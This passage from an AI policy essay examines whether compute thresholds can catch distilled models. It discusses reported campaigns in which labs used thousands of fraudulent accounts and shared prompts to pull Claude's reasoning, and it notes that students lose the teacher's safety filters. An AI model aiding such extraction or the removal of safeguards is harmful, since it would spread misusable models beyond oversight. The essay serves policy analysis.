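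Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only if it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They reason that a 2% fall in loss is the smallest improvement one can reliably detect, and that under the standard scaling law this takes 14.4% more compute:

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

This rule would miss every one of DeepSeek's students, because their fine-tuning fell far short of 15%. Hindustan Times reports a study from July 2026 in which a small DeepSeek model trained on the 800,000 samples improved from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test. Loss on general text poorly predicts how much a model gains from learning to reason. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves mention a training method that brought large gains with 0.1 to 1% of the pre-training compute.

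### Finding the first capable model and finding all of them

Regulators can use a compute threshold to find the first models with a new ability, so that someone tests for it before it becomes common. They can also use the threshold to try to find every model that has the ability. Distillation is a much bigger problem for the second aim.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds for the first aim, which concerns abilities that no model has yet but that one may develop soon, such as giving an amateur real help with a biological weapon. Leading models have tended to arrive in waves, with similar abilities and compute within each wave. A regulator could therefore set the threshold between the current wave and the next, test any model that exceeds it, and raise it if the tests find nothing dangerous. The article explicitly leaves aside what to do once an ability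 spreads to smaller models.

A regulator can let the threshold rise with the frontier and still find the first models to reach a given ability. But to find every model with that ability, the regulator has to keep lowering the threshold as developers learn to do more with less compute.

*The Closing Window* examines an international agreement that would ban training above a set amount of compute. Such a ban works only if developers cannot train dangerous models below the limit. If that changes, governments have to lower the limit, and eventually the training may fit on chip clusters too small to monitor.

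Distillation can shorten the time it takes for a dangerous ability to appear in models below the threshold. Suppose the ability first appears in a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the EU threshold. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, a model trained without distillation could have the same ability with less than 10^25 FLOP after about 18 months. If distillation also saves a factor of 2.5, a student could do so after about eight months. With the disputed tenfold saving, a student could be below the threshold as soon as the teacher was available.

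A student usually comes after its teacher and is weaker, so distillation threatens the first aim less. However, NTele-R1 scored higher than both of its teachers on mathematics contests, though it did not lead the field. A developer could also give a distilled model further reinforcement learning and reach an ability that no teacher had, and the model's own total would leave out much of the earlier compute. If a company keeps its teacher private, the student may be the first model with a given ability that people outside the company can use.

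### The case against counting only the student

Researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind write that policies typically count only the student's training, although the teacher largely determines what the student can learn. As companies distil more of their models, a count that leaves out the teacher could capture less of what makes models capable.

Newer training methods make this more serious than the DeepSeek case suggests. R1's reinforcement learning took about 1 to 3% of its base model's pre-training compute, so a student that skipped it saved very little. According to Hindustan Times, American developers now spend more than half their computing resources on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from 5% in early 2024. If half of a teacher's training compute went into reinforcement learning and a student of the same size could learn the results from the teacher's written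 answers, the student would need little more than half the teacher's total compute, and a smaller student would need even less.

Casper and colleagues object to narrow counts and would count all the compute a project uses, including for training a teacher and curating data. They argue that if a law exempts the training of teachers, developers have a reason to do more of their work there. Sara Hooker, in a 2024 paper that Pistillo and Villalobos quote, objects more broadly that a threshold ignores many techniques that greatly improve a model without adding to its training FLOP.

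Counting the whole chain would give a better record of what went into a student, but it would not fully answer Hooker, because the total could still be a poor measure of ability. Epoch AI points out that researchers still have a poor understanding of how much each kind of training compute adds to capability. The total would also leave out the compute developers use to train reward models, which judge another model's answers during reinforcement learning, and to build practice environments with other models. Tools such as web search also improve the finished product without any more training.

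Counting the whole chain can mislead in the other direction, by overstating what a student can do. DeepSeek's 1.5B student has a whole-chain total of 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than R1's own, but it has far less knowledge and ability. A law that relied only on whole-chain totals would treat the two models as equals.

### The case for keeping compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of a threshold, which is only to pick out models for closer scrutiny. Other laws already use crude measures this way. The EU's Digital Services Act uses a count of 45 million monthly users to decide which online platforms must assess their systemic risks, and American environmental regulators check a contaminant's concentration before ordering a full risk assessment.

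Without a compute threshold, regulators would have to test every new model or choose which ones to test by another measure. Transformer argues that testing everything would take thousands of evaluations, mostly of harmless models, and that only the largest companies could easily bear the cost. One alternative measure, the number of users, is available only after release.

Epoch AI accepts much of this, since it expects new capabilities to keep appearing where compute spending is highest. Reasoning models are the hardest recent test of that expectation. OpenAI's o1 probably needed little extra training, and DeepSeek came close to it within weeks using less than 10^25 FLOP of training compute in total. Even so, the ability appeared first at one of the best-funded laboratories. A threshold set near the highest level of spending can therefore cover the first model with a new ability, provided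 it counts reasoning training, but there may be little time before other developers match that model.

Defenders of the threshold can also reply that every capable student needs a capable teacher, which the law may already cover. This helps only if someone has tested the teacher and the results lead to action on the student. That is realistic when one company trains both models and the same law covers both. A regulator that knows what the teacher can do can roughly estimate the upper limit of the student's abilities and has good reason to ask about the student. The reply is weaker when the teacher is unreleased, open-weight or in another country.

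### Unreleased teachers

Meta never released Behemoth, the teacher it used for Maverick. Under Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The duty can therefore begin during training, but its application to a teacher that the provider never intends to offer in Europe is less clear.

Pistillo and Villalobos think the outcome depends on whether authorities verify compute reports and look for models that companies use only internally. California's law partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. But it covers only teachers trained with more than 10^26 operations. If a regulator does not know that the teacher exists, the first model it sees may be a student whose own training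 compute is below the threshold.

### Open-weight teachers

Once a developer publishes a teacher's weights, anyone can use the model to train students, and neither the developer nor a regulator can keep a full list of those students. Casper and colleagues propose an exemption for free open models that would leave the teacher's compute out of the student's total, unless the student's developer had recently released the teacher.

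Counting only the student is reasonable for new abilities, since anyone can already use the teacher, but a student can still make existing abilities available to more people. R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs several powerful chips just to hold them in memory, while the 32B student needs about a twentieth of the memory at the same precision. *The Closing Window* notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or more chips to train but only a few to run. A good student needs even fewer to run, so more people can run it on hardware that no authority monitors.

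The exemption also produces a strange result for Ultra. Meta's Llama and DeepSeek's R1 were both free to download, so the rule would exclude their training from Ultra's total and leave little more than NVIDIA's own work, which began with 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP of retraining. Ultra, which was briefly the most capable open model, would drop from above 10^25 FLOP to far below it. Casper and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest that regulators may want special rules for developers that build on an open model already above a threshold.

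### Foreign teachers and the evidence from 2026

The hardest case for the reply is a student whose teacher belongs to a foreign company that never agreed to the distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

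By September the reported numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, reports that one distillation case involved its most capable class of models. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), Anthropic links more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. It traced them to a single effort because more than 3,500 accounts used the same prompt to extract the model's reasoning. It also attributes over 12 million exchanges in 14 days to DeepSeek. Hindustan Times puts the total at more than 180 million messages from five companies in five months.

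These figures come from a company with a commercial interest in stopping the practice. American security agencies made similar accusations two days before the report came out. China's commerce ministry says the agencies' accusations have no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). The number of exchanges also doesn't measure the number of training samples. For example, Exame reports that Anthropic accuses Moonshot of passing some of its customers' questions to Claude and showing the customers Claude's answers.

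Even so, the numbers give a sense of scale. The exchanges that Anthropic links to Alibaba are almost 190 times as numerous as the samples behind DeepSeek's students. If each were as long as one of those samples, they would contain about 810 billion tokens, and training a model with 100 billion active parameters on all of them once would take

6 × 100 billion × 810 billion ≈ 4.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

That is less than a twentieth of the EU's 10^25 threshold, so even a campaign of this size would add little to the student's compute. The developer still has to train a base model. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* also cites Anthropic's view that distilling at scale takes substantial compute, so limits on chip exports can restrict it.

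Hindustan Times reports that Chinese models are about three to six months behind the best American ones, and that Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates the gap could almost double without distillation. If he is right, distillation could shorten the delay between an ability's first appearance in America and its arrival in Chinese models by almost three to six months. A regulator who relies on the first model as a warning would then lose a large part of the time available to prepare. This is one expert's estimate, and the same article reports that much of China's progress is homegrown.

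ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, offers a partial test. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would not use distillation to improve its models. He reportedly said that distillation can keep closing the gap with the leaders but makes it hard to truly overtake them. He also acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind because of this decision. That fits Khan's estimate, but one company's experience can't show how large the effect is.

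Laboratories that distil other developers' models may not always depend on them. CNAS (2026) argues that Chinese developers keep the gains from each generation of American models they distil, and that those gains could help them automate their own research. MiniMax already claims that one of its models assisted in its own training. A laboratory that began by imitating others could eventually be the first to produce a model with some new ability, and the model's own training total would leave out much of the compute behind it.

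Companies can make distillation harder, but they can't stop it. Anthropic says its new measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99% and may cost it 5 to 7% of its revenue, but that the reduction may not last. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) concludes that technical measures alone are unlikely to change the incentives behind distillation and that governments might need broader policies. A regulator shouldn't assume that developers outside the law's scope will be unable to distill a covered teacher.

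### Safeguards the student lacks

Testing a teacher gives some evidence of what its students might be able to do, but little evidence of what they will refuse to do. Anthropic considers illicitly distilled models unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. This is an expectation rather than a measured result, but there are good reasons for it. A company can run separate filters that block dangerous requests before the model answers, and these filters are not part of the text a student learns from. A student learns to refuse only if its training data contains enough refusals, and samples of mathematics and programming teach it very little about refusing.

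Tests of compressed models also found almost no link between how much of their performance the models kept and how much of their safety. This matters even when the same company trains teacher and student under the same law. The teacher may have passed its safety review because its safeguards worked, while a less capable student without them could be easier to misuse. Covering the teacher under the law therefore addresses where the student's abilities came from but does little to address the student's own risk.

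### Possible remedies

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest covering any student whose teacher exceeded the threshold, or lowering the threshold tenfold for distilled models. Among the students in the table with known teachers, the first change would newly place only Maverick above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and it requires someone to know the teacher's compute. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 FLOP would cover seven more models, including DeepSeek's 32B student but not its 7B one. Neither change measures what a student can do. An early draft of SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That criterion is closer to capability but harder to apply before testing. Epoch AI suggests combining compute with a broader set of evaluations, or regulating whole companies, which would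 put an unreleased teacher and its students under the same duties. The most useful first step is probably the itemized report that Casper and colleagues propose, extended to name every teacher. A regulator could then keep compute as the first filter and test a student below the threshold when its teacher or its scores give reason to.
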